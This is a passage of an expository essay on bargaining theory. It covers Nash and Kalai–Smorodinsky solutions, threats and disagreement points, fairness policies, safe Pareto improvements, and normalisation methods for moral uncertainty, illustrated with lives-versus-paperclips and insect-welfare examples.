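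However, the logarithmic model doesn't make the greedy share less valuable in absolute terms, since having 1.8 times as much is worth the same in both rows of the table. Drexler recognises a related difficulty with the model, which treats a rise from $100,000 a year to $200,000 as equal to one from $100 million to $200 million, although most people who currently had $100,000 would care much more about the first. He also stresses that the parties must face a single decision about the whole expansion. If growth arrived in small steps and they bargained over each one, they would have strong incentives to be greedy every time. And if a party mainly wants higher status or power over others, enlarging the total may not help much.

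Drexler's argument is weaker when one side values resources linearly. If that side bargained with a logarithmic partner over the thousandfold expansion, the Nash solution would give the partner only about 15 per cent of the total. This would still be nearly 300 times what the partner started with, and both sides would have a strong reason to sign, but the linear side would have more reason to hold out for better terms.

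The form of diminishing returns also matters when the parties are unsure of each other's goals. Treutlein considers many agents in separate universes, each with one of two goals. Each agent thinks others are more likely to share its own goal. The less likely an agent thinks the other goal is, the less it expects in return for helping, and so the less it gives. Any help from agents with the other goal also adds up to less, because there are probably fewer of them. Armstrong calls this a "double decrease". Treutlein's formulas give the following gains over what agents could achieve without cooperating, assuming a billion units of resource in the logarithmic case.

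| Chance that another agent has the other goal | Gain with square-root value | Gain with logarithmic value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9.4% |

The percentages for logarithmic value depend on where utility is set to zero, which in Treutlein's model is at one unit of resource. But the comparison shows that uncertainty need not destroy most of the gains from cooperation. An agent with logarithmic value can still devote a small share of its resources to an unlikely partner's goal with little loss to its own.

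### Moral views that are easy to satisfy

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse apply similar reasoning to moral views about the long-term future. On bounded views, more resources hardly improve the future beyond a certain point, while on linear views, using twice as many galaxies well is twice as good.

Suppose most people want a pleasant common-sense utopia, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way, and the minority could take every other galaxy within reach. Most people would get a tiny share of the resources, but both groups would get almost everything they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that society should try to give people with easily satisfied views the few resources they need. This is a stronger case for an unequal division than the square-root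 steel example, where the side that valued lives still wanted more.

The essay *Stratified Utopia* proposes a similar arrangement, in which ordinary human values govern the region near Earth and more exotic values govern distant galaxies and the far future. It estimates that each side could get 99 per cent of what it wants. A critic objected that some people see nature as full of terrible suffering, while others would find a fully AI-managed environment a kind of torture, so the two groups could not compromise. The author replied that people with such views about nature usually care more about distant resources, but accepted that the proposal relies on a contingent fact about human values. Someone who cared only about whether any suffering existed on Earth would need few resources but could still block the arrangement. A view can also be easy to satisfy with good things yet very sensitive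 to bad ones, so MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of what its holders value.

Trade between two linear views is less promising. If each has its own most efficient use for resources, neither gains much by compromising instead of using its own share separately. They can gain more if one use serves both. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might create beings with plenty of both. Views that seem similar may not have such a shared use. Two people who both value worship but follow different gods may have less to trade with each other than with an environmentalist.

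The timing of a deal can also matter. Forethought's essay points out that people might get most of what they want from Nash bargaining today by securing a few goods that they soon have enough of. But if they were already rich, only their linear wants would be left, and these would take far more resources to satisfy. In the steel example, suppose the lives side values its first tonne 100 times as much as each later one, but never stops wanting more. The Nash solution gives it just one tonne. If it already had that tonne before bargaining over another 100, it would get 50 more. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give it about 33 tonnes in the first case, because that solution gives more weight to how much the side still wants. A side that seems easy to satisfy when it is poor may therefore have good reason to postpone the deal.

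Some moral views are neither simply bounded nor linear in the number of lives. *The Saturation View* (MacAskill 2026) presents a theory of population ethics that MacAskill developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* explains that the theory places possible experiences on a map according to their similarity. The first lives of a given kind add a lot of value, but further copies add less and less, up to a limit. An agent with this view would soon stop wanting more lives of the same kind but might still want resources for other kinds. Its partner would need to know how many kinds there were before assuming that a small share of resources would satisfy it.

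### Two players with one goal

The Nash solution favoured the galactic republic when its 1,000 citizens negotiated separately. Treutlein gives a smaller example of this effect, in which players 1 and 2 share a goal and player 3 has a different one. Each player can produce one unit of utility for their own goal, so without a deal players 1 and 2 each have a utility of 2 and player 3 has a utility of 1. If they cooperate, they can produce one more unit to divide between the two goals.

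The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half a unit to each goal, so the players end up with 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5. Under the Nash solution, if the shared goal receives g, the product of the three gains is g × g × (1 − g), which is largest when g is two thirds. The players then have about 2.67, 2.67 and 1.33. (Treutlein's paper prints 2.3 for player 3, but this must be a slip, since only one extra unit is available and player 3 started with 1.)

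Treutlein prefers the Nash solution here. If players 1 and 2 had wanted different things, he argues, each would have received a third of the extra unit, and they should not get less in total because they happen to agree. One could object that players 1 and 2 already benefit from agreeing, since both enjoy everything that goes to their shared goal. They each gain two thirds of a unit, while player 3 gains only a third. Whether this is fair depends partly on whether the extra unit should be divided equally among people or among goals.

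In the steel example, adding negotiators can cancel the effect of diminishing value. With square-root value, one negotiator for the lives side gets 33.3 tonnes under the Nash solution. If a second negotiator with the same preferences joins, the product that the Nash solution maximizes includes √x twice, so it becomes x(100 − x) and the lives side gets 50 tonnes. With 100 such negotiators, it would get 98 tonnes.

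Defenders of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution consider it fairer because they think a party with a better ideal outcome should do better in the deal. Treutlein disagrees. He argues that splitting gains equally makes sense only when the parties have a common currency that is worth the same to each. He worries more that someone might contribute very little to a compromise and gain a lot from it. To prevent this, he suggests requiring that no group of players could do better by making a separate deal. The Nash solution sometimes fails this test, and he concludes that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does no better.

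## Aliens and a pile of resources

A party that dislikes the terms of a deal may be able to do better by fighting. The pseudonymous writer Diffractor, whose posts on bargaining include *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* (2022), imagines people splitting a pile of resources with aliens that have no feelings and will fight over it if they have to. Textbook examples are usually gentler, such as a couple choosing a restaurant, but a couple care about each other and have to live with the result, so these examples bring in ideas of fairness that the mathematics doesn't contain. The paperclip side in the steel example could easily be one of these aliens.

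Diffractor uses an invented word, "chaa", to keep human ideas of fairness out of the mathematics. A chaa outcome stands out mathematically, both sides can accept it to avoid a destructive conflict, and it is neutral enough that aliens have probably thought of it too. What each side could get without a deal helps determine which outcomes are chaa. How strongly each side wants something matters more for fairness than for chaa.

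Diffractor requires a chaa outcome to satisfy Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance. These conditions determine a split of 50 tonnes each in the original steel example, but they don't determine a unique split with the 70-tonne wire mill, where the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions differ. Diffractor sees no decisive reason for aliens to prefer either solution.

Someone who finds it scandalous to give steel to the paperclip side can therefore accept an even split to avoid a fight and still deny that it is fair. But it is harder to be sure that the split is neutral. Some people would divide the steel by need, and others would do whatever is best for the worst-off party. If humans disagree this much, aliens may not accept symmetry either. Defenders of symmetry can reply that both sides need some way to avoid a fight, and that symmetry is easy to discover without knowing anything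 about the other side's morality.

### Three replies about strength of preference

Suppose the couple's worst outcome is cold soup at home. If each partner scores this as 0 and their favourite restaurant as 1, a partner who hardly cares about food gets as much say as one who cares a lot. Diffractor gives three replies to this objection, some of which work better than others when applied to lives and paperclips.

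One reply is that dinner is part of a larger bargain. A partner who hardly cares about food will happily let the other choose dinner in return for choosing the furniture. The steel can be traded in the same way. Suppose the parties must also divide 100 canisters of medicine. Each canister can save one more person, or the paperclip side can melt it down for 10,000 paperclips. If they split each pile equally, they save 100 people and make 50.5 million paperclips. If they bargain over both piles at once, the Nash solution gives all the medicine to the lives side and all the steel to the paperclip side, which still saves 100 people but makes 100 million paperclips.

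The paperclip side's weak preference for medicine affected the deal, but only because that side wanted steel more. This reply depends on comparing one agent's preferences with each other, not lives with paperclips. In this case, the whole benefit of the larger bargain went to the paperclip side.

Another reply is that people often give way because they care about their partners, and their utility functions can include this concern. Suppose the paperclip side valued each life saved as much as 200,000 paperclips. The Nash solution would then give the lives side 62.5 tonnes. If it valued each life as much as 500,000 paperclips, the lives side would get all 100 tonnes, although the paperclip side would still prefer a million paperclips to a life. The rescues alone would give the paperclip side half of its highest possible utility, so it would have less to gain from the steel. This seems hard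 on the party that cares, since its concern reduces its share. The reply also doesn't help with an alien that has no such concern.

The last reply is that entirely selfish partners will bargain as hard for something they want a little as for something they want a lot. This fits the paperclip side well, since it would refuse a bad deal over one paperclip as readily as one over a million, and telling it how much a life matters would make no difference. But this is a prediction about how it will negotiate, and doesn't settle whether it ought to get half the steel.

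### Side payments

Strength of preference is easier to measure when the parties can pay each other. In *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, Alice and Bob have to agree on how to split 100 tokens. Alice can exchange each token for a cent, while Bob can exchange each for $10 million. If they can divide only the tokens, both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give them 50 each, worth 50 cents to Alice and $500 million to Bob. If payments are possible, Bob can take all the tokens and pay Alice $500 million, which leaves him with as much as before and her with far more.

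Payments make the two solutions agree by straightening the frontier. If both parties value money linearly and can pay enough of it, every dollar one gives up is a dollar the other gains. All the best deals then produce the same total, here $1 billion, and both solutions give each party half, as they do with the steel.

A reader objected that this ignores how little Alice can do with the tokens. If she could also exchange them for $10 million each, she would get $500 million, the same as when they are nearly worthless to her. The essay's author replied that no sensible joint plan would use Alice's exchange rate, so it shouldn't affect the division, and that the billion dollars depends on her consent as much as on Bob's. The author added that if Bob had paid for his better rate, he should recover that cost first. Another reader thought that Alice shouldn't expect more than a dollar, the most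 she could have made from the tokens by herself.

The essay also claims that payments make it possible to compare utilities between people. Its reasoning is that Alice would willingly sell Bob a token, so he must value it more than she does. But the sale shows only that Bob will pay more dollars for the token than Alice would, and a dollar may matter more to her than to him.

### A currency for lives and paperclips

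The steel parties could use as currency anything that both value linearly and can pay in sufficient amounts, possibly steel itself. In the example with the medicine, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the lives side all the canisters and about 33 tonnes of steel, because that side can make good use of both piles. If the lives side owned another 100 tonnes of steel that it could use for payments, the paperclip side's ideal gain would rise from 101 million paperclips to 200 million, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would match the Nash solution. The lives side would get the medicine and the paperclip side would get the disputed steel. Each side would value what it got at 100 tonnes of steel.

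What the parties own can matter as much as the bargaining rule. Using steel as the currency values a life at a million paperclips, but only because of what a tonne can produce. Using medicine would value a life at 10,000 paperclips and lead to a very different deal. If the paperclip side owned 5,000 canisters of medicine and used those as the currency instead, it would take the steel and hand over 4,950 of its canisters along with the disputed 100. The lives side would save 5,050 people, and the paperclip side would gain 50.5 million paperclips. Each side would gain as much as it would from 5,050 extra canisters, so this is also an equal split of the surplus.

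If the two sides shared no goods, they might trade influence instead. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes work by Andrew Critch on a single AI agent that acts for several people and maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. The people in effect bet on what the agent will observe next, and the agent gives more weight to the utilities of those who predict well. Influence of this kind would be a poor medium of exchange between lives and paperclips, because maximising a sum would again give all the steel to one side.

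### The hot-dog sellers

The token example has a clear disagreement point, since neither party gets anything without a deal. In many situations, though, each side can keep acting without the other's consent. Adam and Ehud Kalai devised the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, for such cases. It assumes that the parties can pay each other.

Suppose Alice and Bob sell hot dogs, and each must choose between the beach and the airport. The beach has twice as many customers, and Alice sells twice as efficiently as Bob. If both choose the same place, each earns half of what they would have earned there alone.

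| | Alice at the beach | Alice at the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the beach | Bob 50, Alice 100 | Bob 100, Alice 100 |
| Bob at the airport | Bob 50, Alice 200 | Bob 25, Alice 50 |

The CoCo value splits this situation into a game of pure cooperation and a game of pure competition.

1. In the cooperative game, both players receive the average of their earnings. The best they can do is 125 each, with Bob at the airport and Alice at the beach.

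2. In the competitive game, each player receives half the difference between their own earnings and the other's. Both go to the beach, where Alice earns 50 more than Bob, so she scores 25 and he scores −25.

3. Adding the two results gives Alice 150 and Bob 100.

In practice, Alice goes to the beach and earns 200, Bob goes to the airport and earns 50, and she pays him 50. This gives the same result as starting with both at the beach, where they earn 150 in total, and splitting the extra 100 equally.

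This seems unreasonable because Bob gives up nothing by moving to the airport. While Alice is at the beach, he earns 50 in either place. She pays him because he could stay at the beach and cost her 100.

### Paying for threats

Nash's 1953 theory treats threats in much the same way. Each side declares what it will do if the talks fail, and these threats determine the disagreement point. The parties then reach the Nash solution from that point and don't carry out their threats. When the frontier is straight, a threat benefits the side making it if it would hurt the other side more, measured along the frontier, and the gain is half the difference. The table shows how the split of the steel would change if the paperclip side could kill 40 people who are not among the 100 in danger.

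| If the talks fail | Lives side | Paperclip side |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody does any harm | 50 tonnes | 50 tonnes |
| The paperclip side kills 40 people at no cost to itself | 30 tonnes | 70 tonnes |
| The paperclip side kills 40 people but loses 10 million paperclips | 35 tonnes | 65 tonnes |
| The paperclip side kills 40 people and the lives side scraps 40 million paperclips | 50 tonnes | 50 tonnes |

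A free threat to kill 40 people therefore means that 20 more of the original 100 die, even if the paperclip side never kills anyone. The lives side can restore the even split by threatening to destroy existing paperclips, but then both sides have a reason to keep building weapons. Diffractor makes the same criticism of the CoCo value. Under that rule, someone who can do $1,000 of harm for free can demand $500 for not doing it.

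Diffractor objects that such threats work only because the other side is expected to give in. If the talks failed, a party that had threatened something harmful to itself would wish it had chosen differently. Diffractor suggests using a correlated equilibrium as the disagreement point, meaning a plan, possibly guided by a shared random signal, that neither side would benefit from abandoning alone. This would rule out a massacre that left the paperclip side with even slightly fewer paperclips, but it could still allow one that didn't, because that side would gain nothing by holding back.

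The hot-dog sellers also show that there may be several such plans to choose from. Both could go to the beach, or either could go there while the other went to the airport. Neither would gain by moving alone in any of these three cases. But Bob's total after an equal split of the surplus depends on which plan they bargain from. He would end up with 100 if that plan put both sellers at the beach, 50 if it put only Alice there, and 125 if it put only him there. Diffractor acknowledges this problem and doesn't claim to have solved it.

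In the discussion, a commenter defended harsher disagreement points using the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who can choose any policy in advance may do best by committing to go straight, so the threat isn't absurd. The commenter also suggested that the disagreement point could be whatever happens when negotiations fail, but recognised that this would be hard to observe if the parties always reached a deal.

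### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed an alternative to the CoCo value, the ROSE value ("random-order surplus extraction"), which gives threats less influence. For two players who can pay each other, it works as follows.

1. Choose one player at random to lead.

2. The leader picks a move. The follower would normally respond with whatever was best for itself, but the leader pays it just enough to do what is best for the two of them combined. The leader's claim is the most it could keep in this way.

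3. The players then choose the arrangement with the highest total. The leader receives its claim and the follower gets the rest.

4. Each player's ROSE value is the average of what it would get as leader and as follower.

If Alice leads, she goes to the beach. Bob then earns 50 in either place, so she can send him to the airport for a trivial payment and keep 200. If Bob leads, he takes the beach. Alice can then earn 100 in either place, so he can send her to the airport for a trivial payment too, and earn 100. They can then switch to the best arrangement, with Alice at the beach, and she gets 150 of the 250 they earn. On average Alice gets 175 and Bob gets 75, so she pays him 25 instead of 50 for moving.

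ROSE doesn't reward a player for being able to do harm that the other player can't prevent. If the paperclip side leads and adds a massacre of 40 people to its move, the lives side is worse off by 40 whatever it does. This lowers the total they could produce together and what the lives side could get for itself by the same amount. The paperclip side's claim is the difference between the two, so it stays the same. In the steel example, whoever leads can claim all 100 tonnes, so each side gets 50 on average whether or not the paperclip side can kill anyone. Each player is also guaranteed at least as much as it could secure whatever the other did.

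A side still benefits from having a good alternative to a deal. If the lives side could get 30 tonnes without a deal, the paperclip side could claim only 70 when it led. The lives side would then average 65 tonnes, the same as under the Nash solution.

A player can still benefit from threats that depend on the victim's response. The paperclip side might threaten to kill people only if the lives side made certain choices, so that the paperclip side's favourite outcome looked like the lives side's best option. According to Diffractor, the benefit from such a threat is limited by what the threatener gains from it, not by how much harm it could do. A threat that would improve the threatener's position by $10 and cost the victim $100 should bring in about $10. It is also uncertain whether ROSE is the right way to resist threats in general. Diffractor proved that it follows from a few natural conditions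 when one player can act and the other can only pay, but not when both can act freely. Without a common currency, a bargaining problem may have several ROSE outcomes, and the parties would have to bargain over which one to use.

A rule such as ROSE, which doesn't pay people to refrain from harm, may also deny them a profit from useful work. Suppose a baker has made a loaf he has no use for, and a customer would pay up to $4 for it. An equal split of the surplus would set the price at $2. ROSE sets it at about a cent, because it takes almost nothing to persuade the baker not to throw the loaf away. If the ingredients cost $1, he loses money. He could negotiate before he bakes, but the price would then only just cover the ingredients.

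### Partners with other ideas of fairness

A fairness rule isn't much use if the other side follows a different one. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) considers two agents who play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's code. If both always cooperate, each gets 12 points, and if both always defect, each gets 8. Suppose the other agent offers to cooperate in only three rounds if you cooperate in all four, which would give you 9 points and it 14. Accepting would be better than mutual defection, but any agent that could predict you would accept would have no reason to offer you 12.

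Refusing every unfair offer also has a drawback, since the other agent may sincerely disagree about what is fair. Yudkowsky's solution is to accept less than your fair share only if the other side also gets less than its fair share. You might agree to 10 points for yourself and 11 for the other agent. That is better for both than 8 points each, but the other agent gains nothing by asking for more than 12.

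When an offer can't be adjusted, accepting it only with some probability can have the same effect. *Abadarian Trades* (Udell, 2022) recommends refusing offers more often the more unfair they are. In the discussion, Tom Shlomi gives an example in which a fair deal would be worth $10 to each side, but the other side proposes one worth $15 to itself and $4 to you. If you accept with a probability slightly below 2/3, the proposer can expect slightly less than $10 and would have done better to make a fair offer. In general, the probability should be just below the proposer's fair gain divided by the gain it is asking for.

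This calculation doesn't compare one side's utility with the other's. Suppose the lives side thinks an even split is fair, but the paperclip side demands 90 tonnes. The lives side should accept with a probability just below 50/90, or about 56 per cent, whatever utility the paperclip side assigns to each paperclip. The lives side then saves about 5.6 people on average, instead of the ten it could save by giving in, but the paperclip side can expect less than it would get from an even split. This policy deters greedy demands only if the paperclip side knows about it in advance, or if others will learn from the result.

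Yudkowsky points out that the lives side also has to consider where else the paperclip side could go. If the paperclip side could take the same offer to another rescue service with the same policy, there would be an 80 per cent chance that at least one of the two accepted. The paperclip side could then expect about 72 tonnes, so it would gain from making the demand after all.

Yudkowsky's policy takes each agent's view of what is fair as given and sets out how the agent should treat partners who have a different view. *Cooperative Oracles* generalises the idea to more players by giving each a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

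The loss is greater when both sides sincerely disagree about what is fair and both refuse to reward unfairness. Suppose the lives side thinks it should get 80 tonnes because lives matter more, while the paperclip side thinks 50 tonnes each is fair. The lives side won't let the paperclip side expect more than 20 tonnes, and the paperclip side won't let the lives side expect more than 50. A lottery with a 50 per cent chance of the lives side's proposal, a 20 per cent chance of the paperclip side's and a 30 per cent chance of no deal would come close to both limits. On average, it would waste 30 tonnes of steel that could have saved 30 people. If the lives side thought paperclips deserved no steel, it would lose even more, because the paperclip side would have no reason to accept any deal the lives side considered fair.

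In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, Armstrong proposed going all the way to these limits, so that each side gets exactly what the other considers its fair share. This wastes slightly less than Yudkowsky's policy, but a commenter noticed a weakness. If the paperclip side claimed that 60 tonnes was its fair share, the lives side would get only 40, while the paperclip side would still get 20. The paperclip side would therefore lose nothing by exaggerating, whereas under Yudkowsky's policy it would lose a little each time it asked for more.

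A commenter on Udell's essay argued that committing to a policy like this is an attempt to win a race to make commitments, not a way to prevent one. If the other side has already committed to an unequal split, refusing it only prevents a beneficial trade. The commenter also asked why someone who could influence offers by rejecting them would settle for a fair share. Shlomi replied that a partner who reasons the same way would also hold out for more, so both would lose. This is a good answer for similar agents, but an alien may not reason as humans do.

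### Limiting the damage when talks fail

If refusing a deal means going to war, even a small chance of refusal may be too dangerous. A safe Pareto improvement changes how the parties would otherwise act in a way that is certain to leave none of them worse off. For example, two countries that would go to war over some territory might instead hold a lottery for it, in which each has the same chance of winning as it would have had in the war.

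The two sides still need a reason to adopt the same change. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024) summarises work by DiGiovanni and colleagues on agents, such as advanced AI systems, that can verify each other's decision procedures. Suppose the paperclip side and the lives side each demand 90 tonnes of steel. Because these demands are incompatible, the paperclip side kills 40 people and the lives side scraps 40 million paperclips. Each side could add a clause to its strategy that rules out attacking if the other has a matching clause. If both did, they would still get no steel, but they would do no further harm.

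The clause doesn't make either side's demands less credible, because both bargain exactly as they would have without it. It has no effect if they reach a deal, and it leaves both better off if they fail. But a side that became greedier because failure was less dangerous could make failure more likely, so DiGiovanni and colleagues make the clause conditional on the other side bargaining as it would have without the clause.

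They prove that agents have an individual incentive to use strategies that guarantee each of them at least as much as its least favourite efficient deal. For the lives side, that is the deal in which the paperclip side gets all the steel. Yudkowsky's approach can provide the same guarantee if everyone follows it, but he didn't prove that each agent would choose to. The proof assumes that the agents commit simultaneously, can verify each other's commitments, and know what the other side wants. It also makes mild assumptions about their beliefs about each other.

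The guarantee can't be made stronger in general, because a side may expect its opponent to concede once talks have failed, and so insist on its own favourite deal in the clause as well. In the steel example, the parties could avoid the attack that would have killed 40 people and still fail to get the steel that could have saved the other 100.

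## Moral theories that disagree about how much is at stake

Bargaining theory may also help a single person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Suppose Maya can fund one of four projects and takes two theories seriously. On the human theory only people matter, and on the insect theory only insects matter. Her degree of confidence, or credence, is 65 per cent in the human theory and 35 per cent in the insect theory.

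| Project | People saved | Insects saved |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 14 | 0 |
| Safer farming | 8 | 10 million |
| Road repairs | 6 | 0 |
| Insect reserve | 0 | 10 million |

A popular approach is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a theory. For each option, Maya would multiply its choiceworthiness on each theory by her credence in that theory, then add the results. If she counts each person and each insect as 1, the hospital scores 0.65 × 14, or 9.1, while safer farming scores about 3.5 million. The numbers on the insect theory are about a million times larger, so that theory determines almost the whole ranking. The human theory only breaks the tie between farming and the reserve.

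Even if Maya were almost certain that insects don't matter, the insect theory could still determine her choice between the hospital and the reserve. With a credence of only one in 500,000 in that theory, the reserve, which wouldn't save any people, would score 20 to the hospital's 14.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) defines fanaticism as a theory dominating someone's behaviour despite their low credence in it. The paper avoids this by replacing the average across theories with a median or with a mean that leaves out extreme values. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes a woman who spends nearly all her time and money trying to relieve insect suffering, even though she is almost sure that insects are not sentient. She does this because about 10^19 insects are alive at any time,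 more than a billion for every human. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether she is making a mistake. Someone who always avoids fanaticism must sometimes turn down a vastly larger prize because the chance of winning it is very slightly lower, which also seems unreasonable.

Maya's result also depends on the assumption, found in neither theory, that an insect on one theory counts as much as a person on the other. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) shows how much such assumptions matter. Average utilitarianism judges a population by its average wellbeing, and total utilitarianism by the sum. If the two agree about the value of worlds with one person, then giving everyone in a world of eight billion an extra unit of wellbeing is worth 1 on the average view and eight billion on the total view, so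 total utilitarianism would determine the answer to almost every question about population size. If they agree instead about worlds with 10^100 people, average utilitarianism would determine almost every answer.

### Putting theories on a common scale

Normalisation fixes the unit of each theory's values so that Maya can add them. Zero-to-one normalisation sets the worst option on each theory to 0 and the best to 1. Economists call the rule that adds people's utilities on this scale "relative utilitarianism", and the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a version for moral theories. Variance normalisation gives every theory the same variance, a measure of how widely its values spread around their mean. Maya subtracts the mean from each value and divides by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. The human theory's values have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of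 5, while both figures are 5 million for the insect theory.

A third method makes an extra dollar equally valuable on every theory. Suppose another $10,000 would save two people or two million insects. Saving 14 people is then worth $70,000 on the human theory, and saving ten million insects is worth $50,000 on the insect theory.

The table shows each project's total score, weighted by Maya's credences. In the formulas, u is the value of an option on one theory.

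| Method | Formula | Hospital | Safer farming | Road repairs | Insect reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw values | u | 9.1 | 3,500,005 | 3.9 | 3,500,000 |
| Zero to one | (u − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Variance | (u − mean) / standard deviation | 0.56 | 0.48 | −0.48 | −0.56 |
| Willingness to pay | u / value of an extra dollar | $45,500 | $43,500 | $19,500 | $17,500 |

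None of the last three rows would change if Maya multiplied all the insect theory's values by a million. Even so, zero-to-one normalisation favours farming, while the other two methods favour the hospital. The insect theory puts every project at one extreme or the other, so its standard deviation is large relative to its range. Variance normalisation therefore gives it less influence than zero-to-one normalisation does.

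The willingness-to-pay result depends on what money can buy. If another $10,000 saved only 100,000 insects, saving ten million would be worth $1 million, and farming would easily win. A theory can therefore gain influence because money does little for its goals. The commenter who suggested this method in the discussion of *Intertheoretic utility comparison* recognised this problem and proposed using a broad basket of resources instead of dollars. The commenter also noticed that a theory with diminishing returns can end up with nothing, because the less money goes to its goals, the more an extra dollar is worth and the less weight the theory gets.

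*Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets several normalisation methods in terms of what each theory's advocate would pay to control the decision. Zero-to-one normalisation measures what the advocate would pay to take the decision away from an enemy who wanted the worst result. Replacing the enemy with someone who chooses at random gives a scale based on the gap between the average option and the best one. If a default would be chosen instead, the result is the scale used in Armstrong's Mutual Worth rule. Variance normalisation doesn't seem to fit this interpretation.

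### Equal say

MacAskill and colleagues judge these methods by a principle of equal say, which requires theories with equal credence to have equal influence over decisions. They argue that zero-to-one normalisation fails this test. In their example, Sophie has 99 per cent credence in a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1 per cent credence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying.

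Under zero-to-one normalisation, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as going from the best possible world to the worst is on the utilitarian theory. Saving a family of four is worth only about one five-billionth of that difference, so Sophie must tell the truth, and she would have to even if her credence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001 per cent. Variance normalisation reduces the influence of theories that sort nearly all options into two groups, as it did with the insect theory.

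The main argument for variance comes from the study of voting, where a voter's power is the chance that their vote will decide an election, before anything is known about how others will vote. MacAskill and colleagues similarly imagine slightly increasing someone's credence in one theory without knowing how the rest of their credence is divided. If the increase should be equally likely to change the person's decision whichever theory it favours, the right method is to make the average difference between two randomly chosen options the same for every theory.

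But changing a decision about a pinprick matters less than changing one about a million lives. MacAskill and colleagues therefore prefer to equalise how much the extra credence improves the expected result, as judged by the theory that receives it. They prove that variance normalisation is the only method that does this while using the same scale to make decisions and to measure the improvement. Roughly, when a theory assigns a bigger difference in value to two options, extra credence in it is more likely to change the choice between them, and the change is a bigger improvement by that theory's standards. The expected improvement therefore grows with the square of the difference, and the average squared difference between two random options is twice the variance.

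They also offer a geometric argument for variance normalisation. If each theory's values are the coordinates of a point, its influence can be measured by its distance from a theory on which all options are equally good. Straight-line distance leads to variance normalisation, but another standard measure of distance leads back to zero-to-one scaling. The argument therefore supports variance normalisation only for those who find straight-line distance the natural choice.

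One objection to giving theories equal say is that a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly. If more really is at stake on one theory than on another, shrinking the first theory's values misrepresents it. MacAskill and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say bears on how theories truly compare. They suggest that it could still help to avoid fanaticism, or to make decisions when there is no true comparison.

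The result also depends on which options go into the calculation. Maya's table covers only the four projects in front of her. If she made a separate table for each decision, every decision would seem equally important on both theories. This can lead to cycles, in which she should prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when offered two at a time. MacAskill and colleagues therefore favour a single scale for all the decisions she might ever face. They admit that people will often have little idea where an option falls on such a scale.

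Variance normalisation is also sensitive to duplicates. Suppose Maya receives three more copies of the reserve's application, identical except for the colour of the ink. If she treats them as separate options, the standard deviations change and safer farming now ranks above the hospital. She could avoid this by making the copies share the weight of one application, but she would have to decide which differences between options are irrelevant. As *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes, zero-to-one normalisation doesn't have this problem, because copies don't change the best or worst result.

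### A sum that leaves one player worse off

Variance normalisation is open to Treutlein's objection that maximising a sum of utilities can leave an agent worse off than no deal would. In his example, two players each choose between actions a and b. The table gives player 1's utility first.

| | Player 2 chooses a | Player 2 chooses b |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses a | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| Player 1 chooses b | −1, 3 | −4, 2 |

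Without a compromise, both players choose a and get 0. If all four outcomes count equally, player 1's average utility is −2 and player 2's is 1. Subtracting these averages gives combined scores of 1 for the top left outcome, −3 for the top right, 3 for the bottom left and −1 for the bottom right. The two players' utilities have the same variance, so dividing by it doesn't change the ranking. The combined score is highest when player 1 chooses b and player 2 chooses a, which gives player 1 −1, less than it gets without a compromise.

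Normalisation makes no difference here, since adding the raw utilities selects the same outcome. The problem comes from maximising a sum when player 1 can help player 2 but player 2 can't do anything in return, which leaves player 1 with no reason to take part. This is a strong objection for separate agents, but a weaker one for moral theories, because a theory can't refuse to take part. If Maya had equal credence in two theories with these values, she might reasonably accept a loss of 1 on one theory for a gain of 3 on the other, provided that she could compare the loss with the gain.

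### Moral theories as bargainers

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid such comparisons by treating the theories as parties to a negotiation. They use a weighted Nash solution. For each option or lottery, Maya would raise her gain on each theory to the power of her credence in that theory, then multiply the results. She would choose the option or lottery with the largest product. Multiplying one theory's values by a million doesn't change the choice, and neither does splitting a theory into two identical versions that divide its credence between them.

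Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates for the disagreement point, including the worst available result according to each theory, doing nothing, and a lottery in which each theory's chance of controlling the decision equals the person's credence in it. Another candidate uses the worst result for each theory on the Pareto frontier. Maya's frontier runs from the hospital to safer farming, so this disagreement point would be saving eight people and no insects. The Nash solution then funds the hospital with a 65 per cent chance and safer farming with a 35 per cent chance, matching her credences. If her credence in the insect theory were one in a million, safer farming would have a one in a million chance of being funded.

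A cautious donor may not want such a lottery. Many people torn between helping the poor and helping animals want to split their donation. If each theory's value is proportional to the money its cause receives, the Nash solution can recommend a split. But it ranks a weighted coin toss for the whole donation just as highly, because the expected value on each theory is the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that most people who want to split would be just as happy to toss the coin. They conclude that the method is cautious in the wrong way, since it can rank an act that might turn out terribly on every theory as highly as one that is safe on all of them.

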